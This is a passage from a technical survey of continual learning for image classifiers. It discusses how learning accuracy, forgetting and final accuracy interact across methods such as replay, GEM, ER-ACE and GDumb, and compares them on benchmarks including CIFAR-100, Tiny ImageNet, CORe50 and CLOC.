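*Architecture Matters in Continual Learning* (Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2022) found that batch normalisation can also significantly raise LA when training makes ten passes over each CIFAR-100 task. But a network with higher LA can still end with lower final accuracy. In the paper's comparison of architectures, a wide residual network had an LA of 84.5%, against 74.1% for a plain convolutional network of about the same size, but it forgot almost three times as much and its final accuracy was 12 points lower. These networks differ in more than their normalisation, so the result is a caution about LA in general rather than about normalisation specifically.

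Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling (2026), in *Load Balancing Neurons*, tested whether normalisation keeps a network able to learn over much longer streams. They trained networks on a long series of two-class ImageNet tasks and measured accuracy on each new pair of classes. In an ordinary network, most units stopped responding to almost all inputs, and accuracy on new tasks fell. Batch normalisation combined with a penalty on large weights prevented both, and removing the learned scale and shift helped further. Layer normalisation without the learned scale and shift reached the highest accuracy of all, so normalising each image separately need not make a network worse at learning.

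As CIFAR-100 classes accumulated, Robine and colleagues also compared each continually trained network with one trained from scratch on the same classes, a kind of baseline missing from Pham and colleagues' experiments. Higher accuracy than the fresh network counts as transfer, and lower accuracy as loss of plasticity. A standard ResNet-18 lost plasticity in this test even though it had batch normalisation and a weight penalty. A version without the learned scale and shift beat the fresh network, but the fresh network still had them, so some of the gain may come from removing them rather than from earlier training.

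*Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations* (2026) reports a conflicting result. Networks with batch normalisation lost 11.0 and 9.3 points of plasticity on two long task sequences, and fixing the shift at zero increased the losses to 12.9 and 12.2. Robine and colleagues removed the scale as well as the shift and added a weight penalty. Either difference might explain the disagreement.

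## Where the scores mislead

In the normalisation experiments, a setting that affected only testing changed learning accuracy (LA) by almost seven points. Other factors that have little to do with learning or memory can distort the scores at least as much. Researchers have proposed corrections for most of them, but each has drawbacks or is incomplete.

### Good learners have more to lose

Suppose accuracy on an old task falls from 90% to 45% in one network and from 60% to 30% in another. The forgetting measure (FM) is 45 points for the first network and 30 for the second, although both lost half their accuracy and the first still finishes 15 points ahead.

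Wang, Michel and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Plasticity in Online Continual Learning via Collaborative Learning*, propose relative forgetting (RF), which divides the loss by the best accuracy:

RF = average over all T tasks of 1 − a(T,j) / [highest of a(1,j), …, a(T,j)]

Both networks have an RF of 50% on this task. RF also gives a second link between learning, forgetting and final accuracy. On each task, the final accuracy a(T,j) is at least a(j,j) × (1 − RF(j)), and the two are equal if the network was at its best just after learning the task. Averaging over tasks gives, approximately,

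ACC ≳ LA × (1 − RF)

The earlier identity adds LA and BWT. Here LA is multiplied by the retained share, so improving either by a given percentage raises the right-hand side by the same percentage.

The approximation is not a true lower limit, because it multiplies two averages instead of averaging the products. In an example from the same paper, a learner scores 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% on five tasks just after learning them, and 10% on all of them at the end. Its LA is 20% and its RF is 42%, so the formula gives 11.6%, above its actual final accuracy of 10%. The formula overestimates because the tasks with the highest initial accuracy lost the largest share of it.

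In practice the approximation is often close. Wang and colleagues tested it with a training method in which two networks learn from the same stream and partly from each other's predictions. The method also trains them on distorted copies of each image. They added it to ordinary replay on CIFAR-100, with ten tasks, class-incremental testing and 2,000 stored images:

| CIFAR-100 | LA (%) | FM (points) | RF (%) | LA × (1 − RF) | ACC (%) |
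|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 51.5 | 22.2 | 39.1 | 31.4 | 31.9 |
| Replay with paired networks | 70.9 | 29.4 | 37.7 | 44.2 | 44.5 |

FM rose by seven points, which would normally count against the method. But RF hardly changed, so the gain in final accuracy came almost entirely from better learning. Some of that gain came from extra training, since adding only the distorted copies to replay raised its final accuracy to 38.2%.

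Choosing the method with the lower RF can still be a mistake. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes in 100 tasks of two, Wang and colleagues added their method to GSA, another replay method, with 2,000 stored images. RF rose from 66.9% to 80.1%, but final accuracy also rose, from 12.4% to 16.7%, because LA rose from 20.5% to 80.4%.

RF also doesn't correct for chance. If accuracy on a two-way choice falls from 60% to the 50% expected from guessing, the network has lost everything it knew, but RF is only 17%. Dividing the drop by the margin between the best accuracy and chance would give 100%, but that ratio becomes erratic when the network never did much better than guessing.

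### Bias towards recent classes

In class-incremental testing, a network can get a high LA by answering with the newest classes. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning*, trained a network on the digit pairs in sequence, with ten passes over each pair and no protection against forgetting. Its final accuracy was 19.5%, again about what a network would get by answering only with the last pair. Accuracy on the earlier pairs dropped by an average of 99.7 points, so LA was about 99%. We can't tell from these scores whether the network could still distinguish a 0 from a 1.

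Giving the network the task removes the competition from newer classes. Pham and colleagues tested DER++ with batch normalisation in both ways, on CIFAR-10 in five tasks of two classes with 500 stored images:

| Test | FM (points) | ACC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Class-incremental | 33.6 | 48.9 |
| Task-incremental | 3.2 | 82.6 |

Part of this difference arises because accuracy on a two-way choice rarely falls far below 50%. Even so, most of the class-incremental loss probably came from confusing old classes with newer ones rather than from losing the distinctions within each pair. Pham and colleagues don't report LA for these runs, but FM implies it was at most 76% in the class-incremental test and 85% in the task-incremental one.

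The bias arises partly from the loss. Suppose training has just moved to the second digit pair, 2 and 3, and the network gives an image of a 2 probabilities of 60% for 0, 30% for 1, and 5% each for 2 and 3. The usual loss, cross-entropy, pushes each class's score in proportion to the error in its probability. It pushes the score for 2 up with a strength of 0.95, and pushes the scores for 0, 1 and 3 down with strengths of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.05. Most of the downward push therefore falls on the old classes, 0 and 1. *New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning* (Caccia, Aljundi and colleagues, 2022) found that such updates abruptly shift the features of old classes, because images of a new class at first have features close to those of old classes.

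Their method, ER-ACE, uses different losses for new and replayed images. For a new image, the loss compares only the classes in the incoming batch. In the example, classes 2 and 3 would each have a probability of 50%, so the loss would push the output for 2 up and the output for 3 down with a strength of 0.5 and leave the outputs for 0 and 1 alone. For a replayed image, the loss compares all the classes so far. The network therefore learns to separate new classes from old ones only through replay.

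Too many new images in each batch can also cause bias, but they don't fully explain it. Caccia and colleagues balanced the classes by replaying more old images as tasks accumulated, from none per batch during the first task to 40 during the fifth. With a small memory, ordinary replay still reached only 21.0% on CIFAR-10. SS-IL, an earlier method that separates old and new classes in both losses, reached 30.3% on the same balanced stream.

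ER-ACE is a correction to training, not to the scores, and it can make LA misleading in the opposite direction. These are Wang and colleagues' results on Tiny ImageNet with 10,000 stored images, with BWT worked out from the identity:

| Tiny ImageNet | LA (%) | BWT (points) | FM (points) | ACC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 64.4 | −40.1 | 40.8 | 24.7 |
| ER-ACE | 4.9 | +21.2 | 15.6 | 25.9 |

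Ordinary replay scored high on learning accuracy (LA) and ER-ACE scored very low, but their final accuracies were only about one percentage point apart. For ER-ACE, backward transfer (BWT) shows a gain on earlier tasks and the forgetting measure (FM) shows a loss, because accuracy on those tasks rose after training on them ended, then fell partway back. Wang and colleagues attribute the low LA to the lack of competition from old classes, which limits how much new images can adjust the last layer. Later replay partly makes up for this.

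SS-IL is the extreme case. Caccia and colleagues found that its accuracy on the current task was worse than chance, because neither of its losses compares new classes with old ones. Its ACC on CIFAR-100 was still higher than that of ordinary replay, at 25.0% against 19.8%, because ACC gives little weight to the last of the 20 tasks.

Testing the same network with and without the task label would separate these effects. The task-incremental LA, measured with the label, would show whether the network had learned to tell the new classes apart, and the gap between the two scores would show how much it confused them with classes from other tasks. The task-incremental score can't replace the score without the label, though, because ER-ACE's low LA is a real weakness if a system has to recognise new classes immediately without being told the task.

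### Rival classes and harder tasks

Even a network that has learned nothing appears to forget in class-incremental testing. *New metrics for analyzing continual learners* (Michel, Chierchia and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of random guessing on five tasks of two classes each. Guessing scores 50% after the first task, 25% after the second and 10% at the end, when there are ten possible answers. Accuracy on the first task therefore drops by 40 points, and FM over all the earlier tasks is 16 points. Relative forgetting does not solve the problem, since it is 40% here.

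Pham and colleagues' CIFAR-10 stream has the same structure, so some of its 33.6 points of class-incremental forgetting may also reflect the growing number of choices. Subtracting the 16 points that a random guesser loses isn't a reliable correction, because a trained network may lose less when classes are added.

Michel and colleagues point out that a drop in accuracy can look like forgetting when the network never learned the distinction it fails on. A network can learn to separate class 1 from class 2 in one task and class 3 from class 4 in the next without learning to separate class 1 from class 3. Its accuracy can then drop even though it may still make both of the original distinctions.

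They propose rescaled scores that use random guessing as a measure of difficulty. If C(k) is the number of classes seen after k tasks, and T is the total number of tasks, then

rescaled accuracy after k tasks = [C(k) / C(T)] × average accuracy after k tasks

In the five-task stream, guessing has a rescaled accuracy of 10% throughout. A flat curve means that unscaled accuracy is falling as fast as it would under guessing, and a rising curve means the network is still accumulating knowledge. On Tiny ImageNet, the rescaled accuracy of ordinary replay levelled off after about 65 of the 100 tasks. This was hard to see in the unscaled accuracy, which falls for every method.

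Rescaled forgetting is a network's FM after k tasks, multiplied by a guesser's FM at the end of the stream and divided by the guesser's FM after k tasks. In the five-task stream, the guesser's FM is 25 points after the second task and 16 at the end, so the network's forgetting after the second task is multiplied by 0.64. This multiplier rises to 1 by the last task. Michel and colleagues found that rescaled forgetting rose strongly for sequential training and replay, while ordinary forgetting was roughly constant or rose slightly. The rising multiplier makes rescaled forgetting increase even when ordinary forgetting is constant.

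The main limitation is that both rescaled scores equal the ordinary ones at the end of the stream. The guesser still has 16 points of forgetting there, so the correction helps with the curves during training but leaves the final figures unchanged. The correction also measures difficulty only by the number of classes. Ten breeds of dog would count the same as ten unrelated objects, and Michel and colleagues suggest a broader notion of difficulty as future work. A single-task reference, as used for forward transfer, can correct LA for tasks that are hard in themselves. Correcting forgetting for competition from new classes would need something closer to joint training after every task, to show how far accuracy on old tasks falls even when no data are missing, and that takes a lot of compute.

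### Collapses between tests

Researchers usually fill in the accuracy matrix only when a task ends, so a network can lose nearly all its accuracy on an old task and recover before anyone tests it. De Lange and colleagues tested networks after every update and found that this happens regularly. They named this pattern the stability gap.

Most of their experiments made ten passes over each task, but the gap also appeared with a single pass. With ordinary replay on the digit pairs, forgetting measured at the end of each task was about 5 points, while the largest drops within ten updates averaged nearly 40 points. On CIFAR-10, replay reached a final accuracy of 41.8%, which is respectable for one pass, but accuracy on every earlier task had fallen to zero at least once.

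To capture this, they take the lowest accuracy on each earlier task at any update after the network learned it, and average these values to get the minimum accuracy. Worst-case accuracy then combines it with accuracy on the current task k:

WC-ACC = (1/k) × accuracy on the current task + (1 − 1/k) × minimum accuracy

Learner A, from the earlier three-task example, finished with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 90%, for an ACC of 73.3%. If its accuracy on the first two tasks had briefly dropped to 20% and 30%, its ACC would be the same, but its minimum accuracy would be 25% and its worst-case accuracy 46.7%.

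The gap between final accuracy (ACC) and minimum accuracy can grow even when ACC changes little. De Lange and colleagues used replay to train a model on three tasks of rotated digits. Increasing the angle between tasks from 10 to 80 degrees lowered ACC by 6.6 points and minimum accuracy by 25.1 points, from 94.3% to 69.2%.

They argue that replay has almost no effect when the task changes. The network has just fitted its stored examples, so their gradient is close to zero, while the new task's gradient is large. The replay gradient grows only after the first updates have reduced performance on the old tasks, and it then restores that performance. The same applies to distillation and, as in the two-weight model, to EWC. Both methods showed the gap, as did replay with every past example in memory. On the digit pairs, GEM had larger drops than replay, even though its check on each update might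 seem to rule out the gap.

These scores require far more testing: the ten-pass runs had about 500 updates per digit pair, so testing after every update takes about 500 times as many tests as testing once per task. Testing less often saves time but misses the lowest accuracies. On the digit pairs, minimum accuracy was 73.0% with a test after every update and 91.3% with a test after every hundredth. Using fewer test images also saves time, but it makes each measurement noisier, which tends to lower the minimum. With 100 test images per task, minimum accuracy was 69.4%, compared with 72.3% for the full test sets. Minimum accuracies are therefore comparable only between experiments that test equally often on similar numbers of images.

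Worst-case accuracy also doesn't show whether a network recovers after a few updates or never does. In the ten-pass CIFAR-10 runs, it was 17.9% with replay and 17.8% for plain sequential training, because accuracy on old tasks reached zero in both. The score matters most where a brief failure would be serious, and it should be reported with ACC.

### Guessing the next photograph

Some streams have no tasks, and so no accuracy matrix. The best known is CLOC, which Cai, Sener and Koltun introduced in 2021. It consists of about 39 million Flickr photographs in timestamp order. The network has to predict where each one was taken, and *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning* (2023) lists 712 possible locations. The usual score is online accuracy, the accuracy on each batch before the network trains on it, which seems a natural measure of how well the network adapts.

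People often upload several photographs from the same place, so the last label is a good clue to the next one. Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* with a "blind" classifier that ignores the images and predicts the most common label among the last few. On CLOC, it used the last ten labels and reached 17% accuracy, against 2% for a random baseline. On a stream of landmark photographs with 10,788 classes, repeating the previous label was right half the time.

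Cai and colleagues guarded against this by scoring only the images from the first new album in each batch, according to *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL* (2022). But *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024) reports that several later papers dropped this filter and scored every image.

A network can use the same shortcut without anyone intending it. Hammoud and colleagues trained all the layers of a network either on the most recent images or on a random sample of everything so far. They then compared online accuracy with retention, the accuracy of the final network on test images from the whole stream:

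| Training images | Landmarks: online (%) | Retention (%) | CLOC: online (%) | Retention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most recent | 78 | 7 | 24 | 1 |
| Random sample of the past | 34 | 42 | 14 | 18 |

By online accuracy, training on recent images was much better on both streams, but the resulting networks kept almost nothing. (Hammoud and colleagues call retention "backward transfer", but it is an accuracy and not a change in accuracy.)

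Their alternative is near-future accuracy, which tests the network on images a fixed distance ahead in the stream. They use the smallest distance at which the blind classifier does no better than guessing, which keeps the test images from nearly the same period. This was 256 images for the landmark stream and 16,384 for CLOC. On the landmark stream, accuracy fell by about 70 points for networks trained on recent images but hardly changed for those trained on random samples. Training on random samples now ranked first on both streams.

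Near-future accuracy does not measure adaptation to changes that end within the chosen distance, which is 128 batches on CLOC. The check also tests only whether repeating recent labels beats chance. At a distance where it doesn't, a classifier that used longer patterns in the labels might still do so.

Whether the shortcut is a fault depends on the application. If correct labels arrive before the next photograph, predicting that a user is still in the same city is sensible. But this doesn't show that the network has learned to recognise the city, and an application that gets its labels late, or not at all, couldn't use the shortcut.

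### A method with nothing to forget

GDumb, which Prabhu, Torr and Dokania published in 2020, does not learn during the stream. It fills a memory with an equal number of examples from each class, and trains a new network on them when a test is due. Caccia and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 split into five tasks. With the largest of three memories, it reached 61.3%, compared with 49.4% for ordinary replay with data augmentation.

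One can compute LA and forgetting for GDumb, but they don't measure how any network learns or forgets, because GDumb trains a new network for each test. The accuracy just after a task and the accuracy at the end come from two different networks, neither of which learned the tasks in sequence. On CIFAR-10, with room for 1,000 images, the network for the first test would train on 500 examples of each of two classes, and the network for the last test would train on 100 examples of each of ten. Accuracy on the first task will drop from the first test to the last, but only because the last network has fewer examples per class and more classes to separate.

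GDumb's high final accuracy does not show that it could replace an online learner. Caccia and colleagues used up to 853 trillion arithmetic operations to train its networks, about 50 times as many as for replay. They therefore also report averaged anytime accuracy, which is the average of a method's accuracy on all the tasks so far, measured throughout the stream. They give GDumb a zero because they consider it to have no usable network until the stream ends.

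That zero is assigned by rule, even though GDumb could be measured by training a network for every test. Michel and colleagues did plot its accuracy and forgetting from task to task. But testing after every ten updates on Caccia and colleagues' CIFAR-10 stream would require 500 separate trainings. Reporting accuracy together with total computation would show how much training this takes more clearly than a zero does.

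Averaged anytime accuracy also gives weight to early tests, when there are few classes and the problem is easy. On five two-class tasks, random guessing would average 22.8% over the tests at the end of each task, but score only 10% on the last one. Michel and colleagues' rescaled accuracy is useful because it corrects these intermediate results.

### Reporting in 2026

Some 2026 papers report LA along with final accuracy. They include the study by He and colleagues, the work on personalising small language models and *CL-VISTA*.

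Several other papers report accuracy and forgetting but not LA. Readers can calculate LA exactly from the identity if a paper reports BWT, as Cao and colleagues do, but FM gives them only an upper limit. That limit can be far above the actual LA. For ER-ACE on Tiny ImageNet, it would be 41.4%, while the actual LA was 4.9%.

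## How the trade-off varies between benchmarks

GEM forgets less than ordinary replay on both miniImageNet and CORe50, but its final accuracy is higher than replay's on miniImageNet and lower on CORe50. The balance between learning and forgetting depends on the stream's construction and length, the number of passes, the memory size and pretraining.

### How the benchmarks are built

These are common ways of splitting image datasets by class:

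| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Common splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | 73,257 | 5 tasks of 2 classes |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 50,000 | 20 tasks of 5, or 10 of 10 |
| miniImageNet | 100 | 50,000 | 20 tasks of 5, or 10 of 10 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 100,000 | 20 tasks of 10, or 100 of 2 |
| CORe50 | 50 | 119,984 | 10 tasks of 5 |

"Split ImageNet" can refer to different streams. Cha and colleagues divided 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes into ten tasks. Continual ImageNet presents one pair of classes after another, and *From Generic to Dedicated* (Wu, Wang and Lin, 2026) uses all 1,000 classes.

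How a dataset is split into tasks changes what a score means. Dividing CIFAR-100 into 10 tasks instead of 20 doubles the training images per task from 2,500 to 5,000 and raises the last task's share of final accuracy from a twentieth to a tenth. It also lowers chance accuracy from 20% to 10% if the network receives the task identity at test time.

Replay's final accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 61.3% in the experiments of Jung and colleagues, 28.2% in those of Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues, and 27.9% in one set of runs by Wu and colleagues. Most of the gap arises because only Jung and colleagues told the network which task each test image belonged to. The two lower figures are close even though one comes from 20 tasks with ten replayed images per update and the other from ten tasks with 64 replayed images per update.

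Which dataset is hardest can depend on whether the method receives information about tasks. Jung and colleagues ran DualNet, a replay method that also learns general features without labels, both with and without this information. With task information, DualNet scored lowest on CORe50, at 57.6%, compared with 72.6% on CIFAR-100 and 72.4% on miniImageNet. CORe50 had the highest score without it, at 35.6%, compared with 25.5% on CIFAR-100 and 20.9% on miniImageNet. CORe50 has half as many classes as the other two datasets, which probably matters much more when the network has to choose among all the classes.

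Published error ranges aren't directly comparable. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues drew a new random class order for each run. Jung and colleagues kept the order fixed and changed only the initial weights, so their ranges don't include any effect of class order.

### The same two methods on four streams

Comparisons within one set of experiments avoid most of these problems. Jung and colleagues ran GEM and replay with the same network design and 50 stored images per task, and gave the task at test time:

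| Benchmark | GEM: LA (%) | FM (points) | ACC (%) | Replay: LA (%) | FM (points) | ACC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 91.1 | 12.2 | 82.3 | 95.5 | 5.3 | 91.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.0 | 8.6 | 57.9 | 63.2 | 5.2 | 61.3 |
| miniImageNet | 60.1 | 5.3 | 56.9 | 63.9 | 10.5 | 54.2 |
| CORe50 | 44.2 | 5.8 | 41.5 | 50.7 | 8.8 | 45.1 |

Replay and GEM showed a trade-off between learning accuracy (LA) and forgetting on only two of the four streams, miniImageNet and CORe50. On both, GEM forgot less but had lower LA. Its lower forgetting outweighed the 3.8-point gap in LA on miniImageNet, but not the 6.5-point gap on CORe50. On SVHN, replay learned more and forgot less. On CIFAR-100, the two methods learned equally well, and replay finished ahead because it forgot less.

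### Passes over the data

For sequential training on rotated digits, extra passes improved the learning of each task but lowered final accuracy. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also varied the number of passes for three other methods. The table gives results for one, two and five passes, with LA worked out as ACC minus BWT because the GEM code averages BWT over all 20 tasks:

| Rotated digits | LA (%) | BWT (points) | ACC (%) |
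|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential training | 61, 74, 83 | −8, −25, −40 | 53, 49, 43 |
| Separate input layer per task | 78, 83, 87 | −2, −11, −28 | 76, 72, 59 |
| EWC | 74, 76, 72 | −19, −17, −11 | 55, 59, 61 |
| GEM | 81, 86, 91 | +5, +2, −2 | 86, 88, 89 |

With GEM, extra passes raised final accuracy because the gain in learning accuracy (LA) outweighed the small loss in backward transfer. The real gain may be smaller, since LA after one pass is 86% in GEM's published accuracy matrix, not 81%. EWC was the exception, since it forgot less with more passes and learned new tasks about as well as before. This may be because EWC's importance estimates work best near a minimum of the old loss, and a single pass may stop well short of one.

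Jung and colleagues compared one pass with ordinary offline training for replay on CIFAR-100, miniImageNet and CORe50. LA was 10 to 20 points lower with one pass, but forgetting was lower too. They then kept the single pass and made ten updates on each batch before discarding it. If the other settings were the same as for the replay scores in the table above, the extra updates raised LA by almost the same amount on CIFAR-100 (8.4 points) and CORe50 (8.3 points). But on CIFAR-100 forgetting also rose, from 5.2 to 13.4 points, and final accuracy fell from 61.3% to 58.9%. On CORe50 forgetting hardly changed and final accuracy rose from 45.1% to 51.7%.

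The trade-off depends on the size of the updates as well as their number. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability*, trained networks on ten CIFAR-100 tasks with 10 to 100 passes per task. They compared a constant learning rate, one that decays within each task and then restarts, and one that decays across the whole stream. Fewer passes and smaller initial rates generally reduced forgetting but did not reliably raise accuracy. Continuous decay kept forgetting close to zero but had the lowest final accuracy of the three.

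This is because, under continuous decay, the network can hardly change after the first task. In their theory, the learning rate at update t of the stream is c/t, where c is the initial rate. With c = 0.1 and 3,550 updates per task, the rates add up to 0.88 over the first task, 0.07 over the second and 0.01 over the tenth. GEM did no better than plain training under this schedule. Since its BWT was also near zero, its low final accuracy means that its LA was low too.

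Zheng and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much later training raises the loss on the training data of an old task i. With a constant rate c and N updates per task, the limit is

−G + (βc²L²/2) × N × (T − i)

G is the sum of the dot products between the old task's gradient and the new tasks' gradients, each multiplied by the learning rate. L limits the length of the gradients, and β limits how fast they change. Agreement between gradients lowers the bound on forgetting, while longer training raises its second term. Under continuous decay, that term shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The bound doesn't measure how well the network learns new tasks, so the schedule with the lowest bound can still have the worst accuracy.

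### The size of the memory

A smaller replay memory might be expected to increase forgetting and leave new learning alone. Riemer and colleagues found almost exactly this for GEM on permuted digits:

| Stored examples | GEM: LA (%) | Change (points) | ACC (%) | MER: LA (%) | Change (points) | ACC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,120 | 80.46 | +2.56 | 83.02 | 86.36 | −0.86 | 85.50 |
| 500 | 80.28 | −11.02 | 69.26 | 83.90 | −6.40 | 77.50 |
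| 200 | 79.84 | −24.42 | 55.42 | 84.42 | −9.96 | 73.46 |

With 200 examples, the memory holds one image per digit per task. GEM still checks every update against every old task, but so few images don't reliably show whether an update would harm the task as a whole. GEM's LA fell by less than a point, while its final accuracy fell by 28 points. On rotated digits, LA fell by one point and final accuracy by 20.

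With 200 examples, GEM had the same final accuracy as sequential training in the same experiments, 55.42%. GEM's learning accuracy was 10.7 points higher, but it lost 10.7 points more afterwards.

MER shows the opposite pattern on Omniglot. When Riemer and colleagues cut its memory from 5,120 to 500 examples, LA fell from 69.1% to 28.8%, but accuracy on each alphabet still rose by 3.3 points after MER had learned it. Five hundred examples can't cover all of Omniglot's characters. The characters also arrive one after another, so the network needs its memory while it is still learning an alphabet. The smaller memory therefore reduces LA rather than the later gain in accuracy.

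The benefit of more storage also levels off. On CIFAR-100, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato raised GEM's memory from 200 to 1,280 images, and final accuracy rose from 48.7% to 57.9%. Doubling the memory to 2,560 images added 5.4 points, and doubling it again added 2.1.

Stored examples also help only if the network trains on them often enough. With 8,000 stored images, Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues' replay network reached 34.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100 when each update used 10 of them, and 43.0% when each update used 118. More replay also helped in the one-pass language-model runs described earlier.

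A memory that large also makes the benchmark a weaker test of learning from a stream. GDumb, which uses only the stored images, matched the network that had one pass through the shuffled stream.

### Pretrained features

A network that starts with useful features should learn new classes faster. Jung and colleagues combined the outputs of four layers of a frozen, pretrained network and trained a fresh ResNet-18 on the result instead of on raw pixels. The frozen network had learned from ImageNet, except in the miniImageNet experiments, where it was an object detector trained on a different dataset. These are the effects on ordinary replay:

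| Input to the classifier | LA (%) | FM (points) | ACC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, pixels | 95.48 | 5.26 | 91.68 |
| SVHN, pretrained features | 96.86 | 5.76 | 92.30 |
| CIFAR-100, pixels | 63.20 | 5.16 | 61.32 |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained features | 77.41 | 8.78 | 69.33 |
| miniImageNet, pixels | 63.92 | 10.50 | 54.22 |
| miniImageNet, pretrained features | 74.40 | 13.44 | 63.00 |

On CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet, the network forgot more, but its final accuracy was still eight to nine points higher because it had learned each task much better. SVHN left little room for improvement. On CORe50, forgetting rose from 8.8 to 15.3 points, but final accuracy also rose, from 45.1% to 50.6%.

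Much of the extra forgetting with pretrained features was avoidable. In a second set of runs on CORe50, Jung and colleagues started from replay with ordinary distillation, where pretrained features raised LA from 52.6% to 65.3% and forgetting from 7.1 to 11.5 points. They then added a loss that preserves the angles between the network's outputs for stored images from neighbouring tasks. Forgetting fell to 5.0 points while LA dropped by only 1.1 points, so final accuracy rose from 56.0% to 60.7%.

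Pretraining can also lower accuracy if the features don't suit the stream. When Jung and colleagues froze the pretrained network and trained only a classifier on its last features, replay reached 63.6% on SVHN, compared with 91.7% when trained from pixels. On CIFAR-100 the same approach scored 61.9%, about the same as without pretraining. Features for recognising objects in photographs are probably a poor basis for reading house numbers, and a frozen network can't adapt them. Letting the pretrained weights change raised the SVHN score to 83.7%.

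### Longer streams and loss of plasticity

Riemer and colleagues' two permuted-digit streams have the same 20,000 training examples, but one divides them into 20 tasks and the other into 100. LA was lower in the longer stream for every method they tested on both. With sequential training it fell from 69.2% to 51.7%, and with GEM and 5,120 stored examples it fell from 80.5% to 59.7%. Each task in the longer stream has 200 examples instead of 1,000, so the lower LA isn't evidence that the networks had become worse at learning.

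Researchers test for a real loss of plasticity by training a network on a long series of tasks of equal size and similar difficulty and checking whether it learns the later ones less well. Continual ImageNet, which comes from a 2024 *Nature* paper by Dohare and colleagues, is one such series, and no class appears in more than one of its tasks. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (Lillo and Cheney, 2025) cites the *Nature* paper among studies in which more and more units became inactive, gradients shrank and learning eventually stalled.

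Inactive units are a known weakness of ReLU, the usual activation function (the function that converts a unit's total input into its output). ReLU leaves positive inputs unchanged and outputs zero for negative ones. If a unit's input is negative for every image, its output and the gradient for its incoming weights are always zero, so training can't make it active again. Leaky ReLU avoids this by multiplying negative inputs by a constant slope instead of setting them to zero.

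Lillo and Cheney propose a version without the sharp bend at zero:

f(x) = αx + (1 − α) × x × σ(cx/p)

Here σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. For large negative inputs the slope is close to α, for large positive ones it is close to 1, and c and p set how sharply it changes in between. A randomised variant draws α afresh at each training step. These are average online accuracies over whole streams:

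| Activation function | Permuted digits | Random labels | CIFAR 5+1 | Continual ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 78.9 | 25.8 | 4.8 | 73.7 |
| Leaky ReLU | 84.1 | 98.3 | 48.9 | 85.3 |
| Randomised smooth version | 84.3 | 98.4 | 57.0 | 86.2 |

In the random-label stream, the network must memorise new arbitrary labels for the same CIFAR images in every task. CIFAR 5+1 alternates tasks of five classes with tasks of one, and only the five-class tasks are scored. The gain from replacing ReLU ranges from 5 points to over 70, so a researcher who tested only on permuted digits could easily mistake loss of plasticity for a minor problem. Most of the gain comes from having a nonzero slope for negative inputs, since ordinary leaky ReLU is nearly as good as the new function on three of the four streams.

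In separate tests on CIFAR-100, Lillo and Cheney found that moderate slopes, between about 0.6 and 0.9, gave the best results. About 45% of units were inactive when the slope was near zero. Slopes near 1 left few units inactive, but the loss became sharply curved in places and training was less stable.

The choice of activation function mattered much less when the network trained on all of CIFAR-100 at once. ReLU scored 72.1% and a leaky version with random slopes scored 73.7%, compared with 24.4% and 33.0% in class-incremental training. The class-incremental scores don't separate learning from forgetting, and the scores in the table measure only performance on current tasks, not retention of old ones.

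### Methods under equal conditions

Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues compared nine methods on 20-task versions of CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet in 2023, with class-incremental testing. They tuned each method with 200 trials on the first four tasks. The memory held 2,000 images for CIFAR-100 and 4,000 for Tiny ImageNet. "Refitted" is the accuracy of a new linear classifier that they trained on the final network's frozen features, using all the training data:

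| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100: ACC | Worst-case | Refitted | Tiny ImageNet: ACC | Worst-case | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled stream | 35.3 | – | 45.8 | 26.5 | – | 34.3 |
| GDumb | 18.5 | – | – | 13.1 | – | – |
| A-GEM | 3.1 | 2.9 | 18.7 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 23.3 |
| Replay | 28.2 | 12.5 | 44.9 | 21.2 | 15.2 | 35.6 |
| Replay with distillation | 30.4 | 15.3 | 44.4 | 22.7 | 17.0 | 33.8 |
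| MIR | 29.4 | 11.6 | 43.4 | 21.3 | 15.2 | 33.0 |
| ER-ACE | 29.9 | 14.9 | 42.4 | 23.6 | 16.8 | 34.2 |
| DER++ | 29.3 | 13.4 | 44.0 | 22.9 | 16.3 | 31.5 |
| RAR | 28.2 | 14.9 | 42.3 | 15.7 | 10.1 | 29.8 |
| SCR | 28.3 | 20.3 | 37.0 | 16.9 | 12.3 | 22.5 |

MIR replays the stored images on which the next update would worsen the network's performance most, and RAR alters stored images to make them harder to classify. SCR trains the network to give images of the same class similar features, then assigns each test image to the class whose average features are nearest to its own.

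On CIFAR-100, SCR had by far the highest worst-case accuracy, but its final accuracy was the same as replay's. On Tiny ImageNet, it lost its advantage in worst-case accuracy, and its final accuracy was more than four points below replay's. RAR's final accuracy also matched replay's on CIFAR-100 but was well below it on Tiny ImageNet.

Forgetting in these runs also depends on how one measures it. The ordinary measure of forgetting rose through the stream for every method, partly because each new task adds possible answers. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues therefore also tested the network on the first k tasks with only those tasks' classes as possible answers, and repeated the test later. By this measure, accuracy on old tasks tended to improve. They attribute the gain to underfitting, which meant that later training could still improve accuracy on old classes.

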